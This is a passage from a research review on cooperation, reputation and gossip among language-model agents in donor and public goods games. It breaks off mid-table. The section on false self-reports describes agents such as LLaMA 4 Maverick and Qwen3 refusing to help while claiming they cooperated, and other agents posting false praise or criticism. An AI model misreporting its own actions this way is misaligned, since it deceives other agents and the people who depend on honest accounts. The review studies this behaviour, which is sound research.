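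The strategies give a better idea of what selection could have done. One Claude agent in generation 10 opens with a gift of 62%. After that it gives a "weighted average (76% on A's donation, 19% on B's, 5% on C's)" plus another 19%, up to a maximum of 89%, where A is the recipient, B is the agent A last gave to, and C is the agent B had given to before that. It reduces the gift, to as little as 25%, if the recipient gave less than 24%.

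If everyone else in a population follows this rule and gives the maximum of 89%, an agent that gives nothing keeps all its units but receives a gift of only 25% in the next round. Over the two rounds, its holdings grow 1.9-fold, while those of the other donors grow 3.4-fold. The rule therefore punishes outright refusal effectively.

The rule does not punish moderate stinginess. An agent that gives 64% instead of 89% still receives the maximum gift in return, because 0.76 × 64 + 0.24 × 89 + 19 = 89. The added 19% raises everyone's giving to the maximum, but it also cancels the penalty for giving somewhat less. The stingier agent gets richer than its more generous neighbors, so selection in this population would favor giving less.

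The rule also fails to excuse a justified refusal. A receives more when B was generous, however A treated B. Suppose A gave B 30%, and C had given 50%. Under the rule, A receives about 60% if B had given 80%, but only 46% if B had given 10%. Under simple standing, A would receive more if B had been stingy, because that would justify A's holding back.

### Separating selection from rewriting

Giving could have risen without selection, because newcomers rewrote the advice they read. If Claude tends to choose larger numbers whenever it modifies such advice, gifts will grow even if survival does not depend on generosity. In the best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's newcomers were less generous. Vallinder and Hughes write that a rigorous test would compare newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population, and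 leave this to future work.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out the same gap in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* and show how to fill it, although in a different task. Their 20 agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and differ only in their system prompts. In one market, agents pay a fine for wrong answers and drop out when they go bankrupt. The model then creates replacements by rewriting the prompts of the most profitable agents. Accuracy in this market rose from 37% to 94%.

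In a control condition, Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random and chose at random which prompts the model rewrote. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, half the increase seen in the market. With only ten runs, this rise could be due to chance, but it suggests that selection may not account for all of the market's improvement.

The same control would work for the donor game. Six randomly chosen agents would survive, and newcomers would read their strategies without seeing any scores. If Claude's giving still rose, selection could not explain the increase. The test would be cheap, since one run of the original experiment with Claude cost $10.21.

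### A last round that the agents could not foresee

The agents did not know how many rounds they would play, so the proof by Zhu and colleagues that helping unravels in a finite game does not apply to them. Some agents guessed the length wrong. One Claude agent planned to raise its gifts gradually until round 15 and then lower them, but the game ended after round 12. Another planned to give an additional 7% in "the final 14% of rounds", whereas a self-interested player would give less near a known end.

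Hiding the game's length does not by itself make helping rational. The benefit of a gift is twice its cost, so c/b is one half. If agents treat the chance of another round as their discount factor, the condition for endless games requires them to put that chance at one half or more. The prompt gives them no basis for estimating it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in its repeated games by using a weighted coin flip after each round to decide whether to play another.

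Selection can also respond to an ending that no agent knows about. Pilgrim and colleagues never told their agents the payment rule, yet the population adapted to it. In a second market, which charged for the length of answers but not for mistakes, answers became much shorter and accuracy fell to 10%. In the donor game, a donor gets nothing back for a gift in round 12. Donors see the round number, so a strategy that happens to give less in late rounds has an advantage. Ten generations may be too few for this to matter, but in a longer experiment late giving could decline without any agent reasoning backward from the end.

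### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the full experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet many times. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and then turn them into code. In simulated populations of 12, the types of strategy that scored well replaced the others until only one type was left.

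When all three types started equally common and players made no errors, the cooperative type won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. It did best with GPT-5.4 Mini, winning 53% of runs with the basic prompt and 70% when the model first criticized and revised its strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar contrasts this with GPT-4o's last place in the donor game and suggests that a model's generation affects how cooperative it is.

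The changed ranking is probably due more to the different task than to the newer model. The same table includes earlier results for the 2024 models under the same procedure, in which GPT-4o's cooperative strategies also won 53% of runs with the basic prompt, compared with 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o was therefore already about as cooperative as Claude in this game. Players meet the same opponent for 1,000 rounds, so they can rely on direct reciprocity and don't need reputation.

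### Populations of different models

In the donor game, every agent in a run used the same model, but agents acting for different people will often be built on different models. Vallinder described one mixed population to The Cognitive Revolution, which began with four agents of each model and added two new agents of each in every later generation. Its scores were slightly higher than those of GPT-4o alone and declined a little over time. Vallinder thinks that the GPT-4o agents first took advantage of the more generous agents, which then gave less.

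The fixed quota of newcomers may have contributed to this result. Two new GPT-4o agents joined in every generation, however badly earlier ones had done, so selection could never eliminate them. Vallinder expects one or two GPT-4o agents would do poorly in an established Claude population, because Claude agents give less to those who have given little, but he had not tested this.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The users then tended to copy the choices of others who earned more, which allowed unsuccessful models to disappear. The models had written all their strategies in advance, so rewriting between generations could not bias the outcome.

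The agents played three group games, including a public goods game. In larger groups, selfish agents came to dominate and earnings were low. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones, so they could not reward anyone for a good record.

Tewolde and colleagues found that selection can also work in the opposite direction. They paired six recent models in every combination across four games. The models consistently did not cooperate when they played a game only once. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms: repeated play with the same partner, reputation, a mediator that could act for the players, or contracts that let players pay one another for cooperating. In the reputation version, players met new partners each round and saw those partners' past interactions.

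Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation among capable models. Repetition worked much less well when partners varied. Cooperation under these mechanisms increased when Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection for higher individual payoffs. The result probably differs from that in Willis and colleagues' larger groups because each mechanism let players make cooperation profitable, while anonymous players had little means of rewarding cooperators or avoiding free riders.

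## Language-model populations that gossip or watch one another

In Vallinder and Hughes' experiment, the program put an accurate record of the recipient's gifts into each donor's prompt, and the agents never exchanged messages during play. Agents that act for different people may lack such a record and have to rely on what others report. Several teams have therefore let language-model agents send messages about one another, or changed who can see what an agent does.

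### Gossip in the donor game

Zhu and colleagues built a system called ALIGN to test whether public gossip leads self-interested agents to help. Nine agents built on the same model play 36 encounters, exactly enough for every pair to meet once, so each agent is a donor four times. Helping costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 5. With gossip, an encounter goes as follows:

1. The donor reads its own history and a public log of all earlier messages, then helps or refuses.
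2. The recipient sees the choice, picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of up to 150 words.
3. The message joins the log, which every agent can read for the rest of the game.

In the condition without gossip, the researchers omit the last two steps and tell donors in the prompt that nobody else will observe their choice. With or without gossip, the prompt describes the agent as "self-interested, far-sighted, rational". In the endless game, the researchers also tell agents that the rounds continue indefinitely, although the game stops after 36.

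The table shows how often donors helped, with standard errors over five runs:

| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o Mini** (chat) | 36% ± 8 | 99% ± 1 | 96% ± 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat** (chat) | 0% | 94% ± 2 | 0% |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** (chat) | 0% | 94% ± 3 | 54% ± 15 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** (chat) | 8% ± 3 | 60% ± 22 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner** (reasoning) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
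| **o4-mini** (reasoning) | 0% | 98% ± 2 | 2% ± 1 |
| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** (reasoning) | 0% | 73% ± 16 | 0% |
| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** (reasoning) | 0% | 69% ± 24 | 0% |

In the endless game, gossip raised helping in all eight models. The averages for Gemini and Qwen are misleading, though. Their errors are about as large as five runs can produce, so some runs must have ended near full helping and others near full refusal. Theory allows both outcomes, since universal refusal remains an equilibrium even with gossip.

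The effect of gossip also depended on the game. In a second game, both players chose at the same time and then wrote about each other. With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner again helped every time, but LLaMA 4 Maverick helped only 17% of the time. GPT-4o Mini helped 95% of the time with gossip, but it already helped 91% of the time without it, so there was little room for an increase.

As in many gossip experiments with people, the comparison in the table doesn't separate the effect of hearing about others from the effect of being talked about. With gossip, the prompt also includes a statement that future agents may take past messages into account and an instruction for recipients to judge whether the donor is trustworthy. The agents therefore don't have to discover that reputations might matter, though they still have to work out that helping is worth what they give up.

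### A known end and less patient agents

Self-interested players who know which round is the last should never help, and with gossip all four reasoning models almost always refused. Two of the four chat models still helped. Without gossip, seven of the eight models never helped when they knew which round was last. The published figure for the eighth, GPT-4o Mini, is 23%, but this is probably a copying error, because the whole row is identical to the model's row for the second game and the payoffs in it fit only that game.

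Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, while chat models often help when it doesn't benefit them. The evidence for this contrast comes from few models. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only one they tested both with and without lengthy reasoning, and it refused to help every time in both modes in the game with a known end. GPT-4o Mini and LLaMA 4 Maverick account for the whole difference between the two groups in that game.

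The prompt may also have made agents more likely to refuse. In the main tests, it apparently included a passage on game theory that instructs agents to reason backward from the last round when a game has a known end, which favors refusing in every round. The researchers report results without this passage only for endless games, where removing it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate of helping from 60% to 91% and lowered LLaMA 4 Maverick's from 94% to 58%.

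A test that varied the discount factor, which sets how much agents value later payoffs, gives better evidence for the conclusion. Helping can raise an agent's long-term payoff only if the factor is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never helped when the prompt set the factor at 0.1, but helped 80% of the time at 0.5 and always at 0.99. o4-mini helped 1%, 97% and 98% of the time at the same settings. GPT-4o Mini helped every time even at 0.1, where a good reputation could not make up for the cost of helping, so gossip made it more helpful for some reason other than its own long-term payoff.

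### A constant refuser, two liars and false self-reports

When nearly everyone helps, it is hard to tell whether donors consider reputations. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding a "greedy" agent that always refused to help and never sent a message. The others wrote mostly negative messages about it, and they helped it less as its encounters accumulated. No pair met twice, so later donors must have learned about its refusals from the log.

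Because the greedy agent stayed silent, no report reached the log when a donor refused to help it. The other agents therefore never had to decide whether to treat such a refusal as justified, as simple standing does, or hold it against the donor, as image scoring does. This limits how well the test can distinguish the two rules.

The researchers also added two colluding agents that always refused to help, falsely praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking public messages against their own experience. However, agents in this game can check very little. They have never met their current partner before, so they can only recognize lies about encounters they took part in, for example when they helped somebody who then reported a refusal.

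This was a fairly mild attack. If the colluders followed the standard schedule, they met each other only once, so they had one chance to post false praise about an encounter between them. They were also outnumbered. In Sommerfeld and colleagues' experiments with people, a lone false comment did little harm, but donors followed false comments when these were the majority.

Some agents lied without being instructed to. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and Qwen3 condemned a donor that had just helped. As in the theory, recipients neither gained nor lost from what they said about a donor.

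Donors do have a reason to lie about themselves. In a further test, they could post their own account of what they had done, alongside the recipient's message:

| Model | Helped, recipient reports only | Helped, donor reports too | Honest donor reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **o4-mini** | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat** | 94% | 73% | 88% |
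| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 94% | 15% | 15% |

Zhu and colleagues write that gossip still promotes cooperation in most models. It did in five, but in the other three helping fell by at least 50 percentage points. LLaMA 4 Maverick's two figures of 15% suggest that it claimed to have helped nearly every time, whether or not it had. In one example, a Qwen3 agent reasoned that the recipient would contradict its false claim, but that others might not know whom to believe so early in the game. It refused to help and reported that it had cooperated. The researchers class two of the three models in which helping fell as reasoning models, so that label doesn't predict honesty.

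### Reputations that decide whom agents meet

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents can choose their partners, unlike donors in ALIGN. Its 20 agents, built on GPT-4o mini, start without any connections. Some have prosocial personalities and others selfish ones.

After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It also records how it thinks others see it. If the encounter left it satisfied or dissatisfied, it may tell a third agent, which then revises its own opinion of the partner. Each time an agent revises its opinion of another, it decides whether to keep that agent as a future partner. A listener can cut a tie because of gossip, but it can't form one with an agent it has never met.

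Ren and colleagues tried this in a prisoner's dilemma, in a voluntary energy-saving program like the Californian one, and in an investment game in which trustees can break their promises. They also removed parts of the system. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy program | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full system** | 93% | 85% | 98% |
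| **Reputations, no gossip** | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| **Gossip, no reputations** | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| **Neither** | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In RepuNet, gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points once agents kept written reputations of the partners they had met. Agents who can return to good partners and drop bad ones can rely on direct reciprocity and partner choice, so they need news about strangers less. In ALIGN, where each pair meets once, agents can learn about a new partner only through gossip. RepuNet is therefore good evidence that reputations and partner choice together keep these agents cooperating, but only weak evidence of indirect reciprocity.

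The system produced clusters of well-regarded agents and left those with bad reputations isolated. In the energy program, about 90% of the gossip was positive, and agents that others talked about more had better reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with people, who they say prefer negative gossip. The agents' gossip may have been positive partly because there was little to complain about, since 85% of them were taking part by the end.

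Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet seeds the population with altruists. The runs without reputations or gossip began with the same mixture of personalities, and cooperation fell to between 9% and 19%, so the altruists were not enough on their own, though they may still be necessary. Anastassacos and colleagues' reinforcement learners settled on refusing everyone until fixed helpers made up a fifth of the population. Without a RepuNet run that has only selfish agents, we can't rule out that RepuNet also depends on altruists.

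### Repeating a human experiment with agents

Cross and colleagues repeated Feinberg and colleagues' public goods game with GPT-4o agents, so they had human data to compare their agents with. They ran each version five times with 24 agents, which played in groups of four. Every agent had a persona, such as an altruistic charity director or a ruthless executive. Before each decision, the program prompted the agent to describe its approach to such games and predict how the other players would behave.

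These agents gave more when others could gossip about them, but the option to exclude someone made no clear difference, and contributions in the basic game did not decline as they had with people. The researchers then added a prompt asking for the best long-term strategy, with the instruction to focus on "selfishly maximizing your own earnings". The table shows average contributions over six rounds, out of 60 points:

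| Game | People | Agents with personas | The same agents, told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | 17.5 | 27.4 | 12.5 |
| **Gossip** | 29.8 | 35.5 | 30.4 |
| **Gossip with exclusion** | 42.9 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

The extra prompt cut contributions by more than half in the basic game but hardly changed them where groups could exclude a free rider. The reasoning models in ALIGN, which were also told to be self-interested, showed a similar pattern. Such agents give little by default and much more when their reputation affects what they earn.

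With the prompt, the agents reproduced five of the six effects the researchers set out to match. The exception was that contributions in the gossip game stayed level instead of falling. The effects also differed in size from those in people. Adding gossip raised contributions by about 18 points among the agents and 12 among people, while adding exclusion to gossip raised them by about 5 more points among the agents and 13 among people. The agents' contributions also varied far less than people's, despite the contrasting personas. In the gossip game, the standard deviation was 4.3 points for the agents and 16.5 for people.

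The match is partly a product of the method, because Cross and colleagues tried several combinations of prompts and kept the one whose results looked most human. A version that asked agents about their emotions instead of their strategy gave the opposite order, with lower contributions when exclusion was possible. The experiment shows that GPT-4o agents can behave like Feinberg's participants with suitable prompts, but gives little reason to expect this with other prompts.

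Low-contributing agents also changed their behavior less than people did. People whom a group had excluded gave considerably more when they returned. In a simulated society described in *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), agents that gave less than their groupmates received worse evaluations, then weaker ties, and then less access to later groups, but they raised their contributions only slightly. The program uses evaluations to update ties, so that part of the sequence is built in.

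### Contributions in public and in private

Agents may also change their behavior when others can see it, even without gossip. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a public goods game with groups of ten. Each agent started with 10 tokens and chose what share of its wealth to contribute in each of ten rounds. The program tripled the pot and divided it equally, so each contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to the contributor. Agents saw what each member had given in the public condition, but only the group average in the anonymous condition.

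The researchers also varied the model (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3), whether agents knew the game's length, and whether the group contained zero, one or two planted agents that always gave everything. They ran each of the 36 combinations three times.

In anonymous groups without planted givers, contributions typically began at around 55% of wealth and then fell by about 3 percentage points per round, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model with DeepSeek-V3 as the reference. Making contributions visible offset nearly all of this decline, as did adding one planted giver. With two planted givers, contributions rose from round to round.

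Visibility may have worked here because agents wanted to protect their standing in a group they would stay in for all ten rounds, or because they copied the generous members they could now see. It cannot have worked by letting agents reward individual contributors, since everyone shares the pot.

Hu and colleagues then put each agent in a single round with nine strangers, letting it keep only its last summary of its beliefs. Giving depended on the model, and agents from groups with planted givers generally gave no more than the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave generously, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. GPT-4.1 gave more after games with both visible contributions and two planted givers, but this may be chance, because only six games had that combination and they tested many combinations.

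They take the result as evidence that the agents complied with a norm without internalizing it. The test seems too severe to show whether they internalized it, because a single anonymous round with strangers removes every reason to guard a reputation, and deleting the history removes most of what an agent could have learned. People do sometimes carry cooperation over, though. In Wu, Balliet and Van Lange's experiment, participants who had been able to gossip were more trusting and generous in a later game without gossip.

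In a separate experiment, Cross and colleagues changed only whether others would learn of an agent's choice. The agent watched somebody keep all of a $10 endowment and could pay $2 to take $6 from them. When the prompt said that the agent's next partner would hear of its decision, 64.8% punished, compared with 48.9% when it said the decision would stay private. Next partners who knew of the decision sent punishers about 50% of their money and non-punishers 41%, so agents benefited from a reputation for punishing. The researchers offer the private-condition result as a prediction about people, which they have not yet tested.

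### Which effects recur

The four main studies differ in nearly everything that could matter about gossip:

| Study | Who reports | Who learns of it | False reports | Response to a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhu and colleagues** | The recipient, and in one test the donor | Everyone | Possible, and planted in one test | Refuse to help |
| **Ren and colleagues** | Either partner, if it chooses | A third agent | Possible, not tested | Defect or cut the tie |
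| **Cross and colleagues** | Any group member | The person's next group | Possible, not tested | Contribute less, or vote to exclude |
| **Hu and colleagues** | The program | The whole group | None | Contribute less |

Despite these differences, agents in each study gave more when others would learn what they had done, although in RepuNet gossip added little once agents kept their own opinions. The effect appears whether agents give to one recipient or to a group, and in models from several companies, all from 2025 or earlier.

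The results for exclusion are less consistent. In the repetition of Feinberg's game, exclusion helped only the agents instructed to be selfish. In RepuNet, agents could always cut ties, so the effect of exclusion alone is unknown. The effect of audience size is also hard to judge, because no study with language models varied it alone. Wu and Silva did this with reward-trained agents and conclude that audience size shaped cooperation in both of their games, though the effect was clearer in Harvest, the apple-gathering game.

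Almost all the evidence about dishonesty comes from ALIGN, where the outcome depended on the model. The other studies allowed agents to write false messages but gave them no strong reason to do so.

Unlike most of these designs, the one in *SODE* (2026) separates agents' concern for their own reputation from their response to a partner's. Much like Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment with people, it varies the partner's public record and, independently, whether the agent is told that its choice will change a score future opponents can see or that the choice is anonymous.

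### Gossip that nobody asked for

ALIGN requires a message after every encounter, and the other gossip studies prompt agents to consider sending one. Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026), in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, looked for gossip on Moltbook, a public forum whose account holders are AI agents. They compared Moltbook with PTT, a large Taiwanese forum used by people, and classed any post that judged a specific person or agent outside the conversation as gossip.

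In random samples of 1,500 posts from each forum, 13.8% of the human posts and 2.3% of the agents' posts contained such gossip, not counting gossip about human celebrities. More than half of the agents' posts were automated messages about crypto tokens. Without those, the agents' figure rises to 5.3%. About two thirds of the agents' gossip concerned other agents, and roughly a fifth concerned their own human operators.

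On both forums, the first reply usually agreed with the judgment, but people were more likely than agents to argue about it afterward. At least one reply disputed the judgment in 65.1% of the human threads and 21.3% of the agents' threads. The difference remained when Hua and colleagues compared the same number of early replies in each thread. After they corrected for errors by the language model that classified the replies, human threads were still between 1.5 and 3.6 times as likely as agents' threads to include a dispute.

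If agents rarely dispute what others say about a third party, a false report could last longer than it did in ALIGN, where some agents discounted false criticism. The forum data don't show whether this happens, because the researchers did not check which judgments were accurate. The agents' figure also comes from only 61 threads, and the forums differ in language, age and subject. Most of the human gossip about peers came from a relationships board, where partners and exes are the main topic. The agents mostly judged one another's posts and conduct, and they supported their judgments more often with quotations, logs or screenshots than with what they had seen themselves.

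## How the format of reputation information changes helping

In some experiments, language-model agents learned about strangers from accurate records, and in others from messages written by other agents. The agents' rates of helping varied widely across these experiments, but so did the models, payoffs and instructions. To test whether the format matters, researchers would have to keep a recipient's past conduct the same and change only how the prompt presents it.

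### One history in five formats

Suppose Ben has been a donor five times and helped every time except the fourth. Researchers have used at least five formats for this kind of information:

| Format | What a donor might read about Ben | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| **Running score** | "+3" | *SODE* |
| **Label** | "good" | Pires and colleagues |
| **List of past acts** | "helped, helped, helped, refused, helped" | Wedekind and Milinski |
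| **Chain** | "Ben helped Cara. Before that, Cara refused Dan. Before that, Dan helped Eve." | Vallinder and Hughes |
| **Free text** | "Ben was generous and didn't hesitate." | Zhu and colleagues |

These formats contain different information. A donor who sees only "+3" can't tell whether Ben helped three times out of three or four times out of five. The chain covers only Ben's latest turn, so it leaves out his refusal, but it includes how Cara had behaved. A label shows how somebody has already judged Ben under an assessment norm. Free text can include any of these facts along with the writer's opinion, and it can be false.

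Changing the format of reputation information can change helping by changing what donors know. This happens even when players follow fixed rules. In Schmid and colleagues' simulations, replacing two labels with a graded score let several norms survive errors that had undermined them. A new format might also change a language model's decisions when the facts stay the same, because the model's reply depends on the exact text of the prompt. Most of the available evidence does not separate these two effects.

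### Early tests with GPT-4

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, adapted two human experiments for GPT-4. Their test of downstream helping copied Wedekind and Milinski's design. Ten agents alternated between donor and recipient for six rounds, starting with 4, 7 or 13 Swiss francs. A gift cost the donor between 1 and 4 francs and was worth 4 francs to the recipient.

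Recipients with an image score of zero received help half the time, and those with higher scores received it more often. Donors gave more than 90% of the time when a gift cost 1 or 2 francs, about half the time when it cost 3, and rarely when it cost 4.

The cost of giving may explain part of the effect of reputation. When giving costs little, nearly everyone gives, so recipients have high scores and also receive a lot of help. Scores and help are both lower when giving costs more. If the analysis combined these games, help would rise with score even if every donor ignored the scores. The 50% rate for recipients with a score of zero suggests that it did, since donors in the low-cost games gave far more often than that.

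One player sent points to an agent, and the points tripled on the way. The agent then decided how many to give back to the sender or, in the upstream version, to a different player. In both versions, GPT-4 gave away about half of what it had received. People in the original experiment gave slightly less to a different player than to the sender.

This result is consistent with upstream reciprocity, but also with a preference for equal shares. The points an agent received reflected the sender's generosity, but they were also the amount the agent then had to divide. An agent that always gives away half of what it has would do the same with a windfall. GPT-4's explanations referred mostly to trust and reciprocity or to fairness, so they don't settle the question.

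In a 2024 revision, Leng and Yuan tested eight models with a design that avoids the problem of combined games. Each model observed player A help or harm a third party, then chose between two ways of dividing points between itself and A. They measured how much more often the model chose the division better for A when A had helped. Most models' choices were consistent with indirect reciprocity. The models read about only a single act, so the test doesn't show how they would interpret a longer record.

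### A score with its history

*SODE* tests how five models respond to a longer record. All are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are instruction-tuned, meaning they are trained mainly to follow requests. Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models.

Each trial is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a stranger, in which both players choose at the same time. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The prompt gives the stranger's public score, from −5 to +5, and a list of recent acts that add up to it. For example, a score of +3 appears with "C C C D C", where C means cooperate and D means defect.

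In half the trials, the prompt describes the agent's choice as anonymous. In the other half, it warns that future opponents will see the choice and that the agent's own score will rise by one for C or fall by one for D. The researchers define two measures:

- The **reputation gradient** is the rate of cooperation with high scorers (+3 to +5) minus the rate with low scorers (−5 to −3). An agent that ignores reputation has a gradient of 0, and one that cooperates with every high scorer and no low scorer has a gradient of 1.
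- The **observability effect** is the rate of cooperation when the choice is public minus the rate when it is anonymous.

| Models | Reputation gradient | Observability effect | Cooperation without any information about the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | 0.532 | 0.116 | 60% |
| **Instruction-tuned** | 0.372 | 0.039 | 20% |

Both groups cooperated much more with high scorers, especially the reasoning models. Being observed had a smaller effect, and the instruction-tuned models sometimes cooperated more in private. The last column is a rough guide, because only 10 of the 1,010 trials left out the stranger's reputation.

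Among Engelmann and Fischbacher's human participants, making a donor's record public raised helping by 37 percentage points, about three times the effect in the reasoning models. But they could benefit from a good record for 40 rounds. The prompt in *SODE* mentions future opponents but also describes a single round, and an agent that takes "a single round" literally gains nothing from a good score.

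The gradient may reflect both a willingness to reward good conduct and a tendency to match the move an agent expects. In a prisoner's dilemma, a high score suggests that the stranger will cooperate, so the agent may cooperate too. Matching would not earn it more points, since defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. The donor game avoids this ambiguity because the recipient makes no choice.

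The researchers always showed the score and the history together, so either could have produced the gradient. The length of the history must also have varied, because an even number of acts always adds up to an even score and an odd number to an odd score. In anonymous trials, reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with +5 than against those with +4. The researchers suggest that the models exploit highly trustworthy partners when nobody is watching, but the two scores necessarily came with histories of different lengths, which could also have affected the choice.

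Another part of the study gives clearer evidence that wording can matter. In repeated games, the researchers added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not produce the highest total score. The reminder contained no new facts about the partner or the payoffs, yet the gap between Qwen3's cooperation with generous and exploitative partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. Llama still cooperated slightly more with exploitative partners. The researchers did not try the reminder in the reputation test.

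### Shortening the chain

Vallinder and Hughes also ran a version of their donor game that showed donors only the recipient's latest gift instead of a chain of up to three gifts. In this version, giving increased less over the generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, and the modest increase among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents disappeared.

One proposed explanation is that the longer chain contains second-order information. Another is that it shows how generous the population is in general, which gives donors a reference point for their own gifts.

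The strategies the agents wrote fit the second explanation better. All six Claude strategies printed in the paper start from an average of the gifts in the chain, so, like the strategy described earlier, they generally do not excuse justified refusals.

Averaging could also limit how much one small gift lowers later gifts. Suppose a recipient gave 10% in a population where everyone else gives 50%. A donor who copies the latest gift gives 10% too, and the next donor may copy that. A donor who averages three gifts gives (10 + 50 + 50) ÷ 3, or about 37%. The longer chain may therefore have helped Claude's agents partly by making them punish small gifts less.

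Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the second and third gifts with gifts by unrelated players. Donors would still learn how generous the population is, but not whether the recipient had a good reason to give little. If giving still grew as much as it does with the real chain, the growth would not require second-order information.

Giving agents more information about reputation does not always increase helping. Vallinder and Hughes considered showing donors every past gift, but the models they tried informally could not use that much data. Tewolde and colleagues ran their reputation games with and without higher-order information about partners' past interactions. Cooperation was slightly higher without it, though they acknowledge that their wording may be the reason. Adding information always lengthens the prompt, so these comparisons change both its content and its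 presentation.

### One-bit signals instead of messages

Zhu and colleagues made a more drastic change to ALIGN, their gossip system. They replaced the messages of up to 150 words with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version, all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 was a warning. In the other, the digits had no agreed meaning. The table shows how often donors helped in the endless game, with standard errors over five runs:

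| Model | Free text | Digit with agreed meaning | Digit without agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 99% ± 1 | 100% | 99% ± 1 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat** | 94% ± 2 | 100% | 87% ± 7 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner** | 100% | 100% | 82% ± 2 |
| **o4-mini** | 98% ± 2 | 99% ± 1 | 20% ± 11 |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 94% ± 3 | 81% ± 12 | 10% ± 4 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 60% ± 22 | 47% ± 20 | 26% ± 20 |
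| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** | 73% ± 16 | 56% ± 3 | 3% ± 3 |
| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** | 69% ± 24 | 36% ± 14 | 19% ± 8 |
| **Average** | 86% | 77% | 43% |

When the reputation information had no agreed meaning, helping fell by 79 percentage points in o4-mini and by 71 in LLaMA 4 Maverick. GPT-4o Mini is a poor test of this effect because it also helped when a good reputation could not make up for what it gave up by helping.

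One published example shows how helping can fail even when the signal is informative. An o4-mini donor refused to help, reasoning that a signal without an agreed meaning could not guarantee it any future benefit. The recipient, also o4-mini, then posted a 0 to discourage refusals. Both agents could have used the digits in the usual way, but the donor did not expect others to. Anastassacos and colleagues' reinforcement learners had a similar problem when they split between two meanings for the same label.

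The evidence that free text works better than a digit with an agreed meaning is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals cannot fully replace gossip, because messages also convey judgments and context. Four models did help less with digits than with messages, but runs of the same model varied so much that each drop could be due to chance. In the other four models, digits worked at least as well as messages.

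Apart from the context it provides, free text may also have an advantage because models have already learned in training what ordinary words mean, such as that "generous" is praise and "selfish" is criticism. The researchers acknowledge that their agents may rely on this knowledge. They could test this by limiting recipients to two sentences, "The donor helped" and "The donor refused", which contain no more information than a digit but need no explanation. If these worked as well as 150 words, the extra context would be unnecessary.

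### How to test the format alone

Nobody appears to have compared all these formats in a donor game played by language models while keeping the history the same. Vallinder and Hughes list the medium of reputation information as an open question. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski compared records with comments in an experiment with people, but the comments did not contain exactly the same facts as the records.

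The closest model for testing how format affects helping is a study of a different kind of game. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) varied how prompts described earlier rounds of a routing game. The descriptions differed in how much they included about past actions and past rewards, and in how far they summarized the full history. The agents' behavior depended on these choices, even though the game was fairly simple. Goodyear and colleagues also point out that researchers usually choose a description ad hoc, which makes studies hard to compare.

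For reputation, the main difficulty is to make the formats equally informative. One solution is to tell donors that the recipient's past acts appear in random order, as Swakman and colleagues' participants saw them. The order then carries no information, and Ben's history could appear in four equivalent ways:

| Format | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
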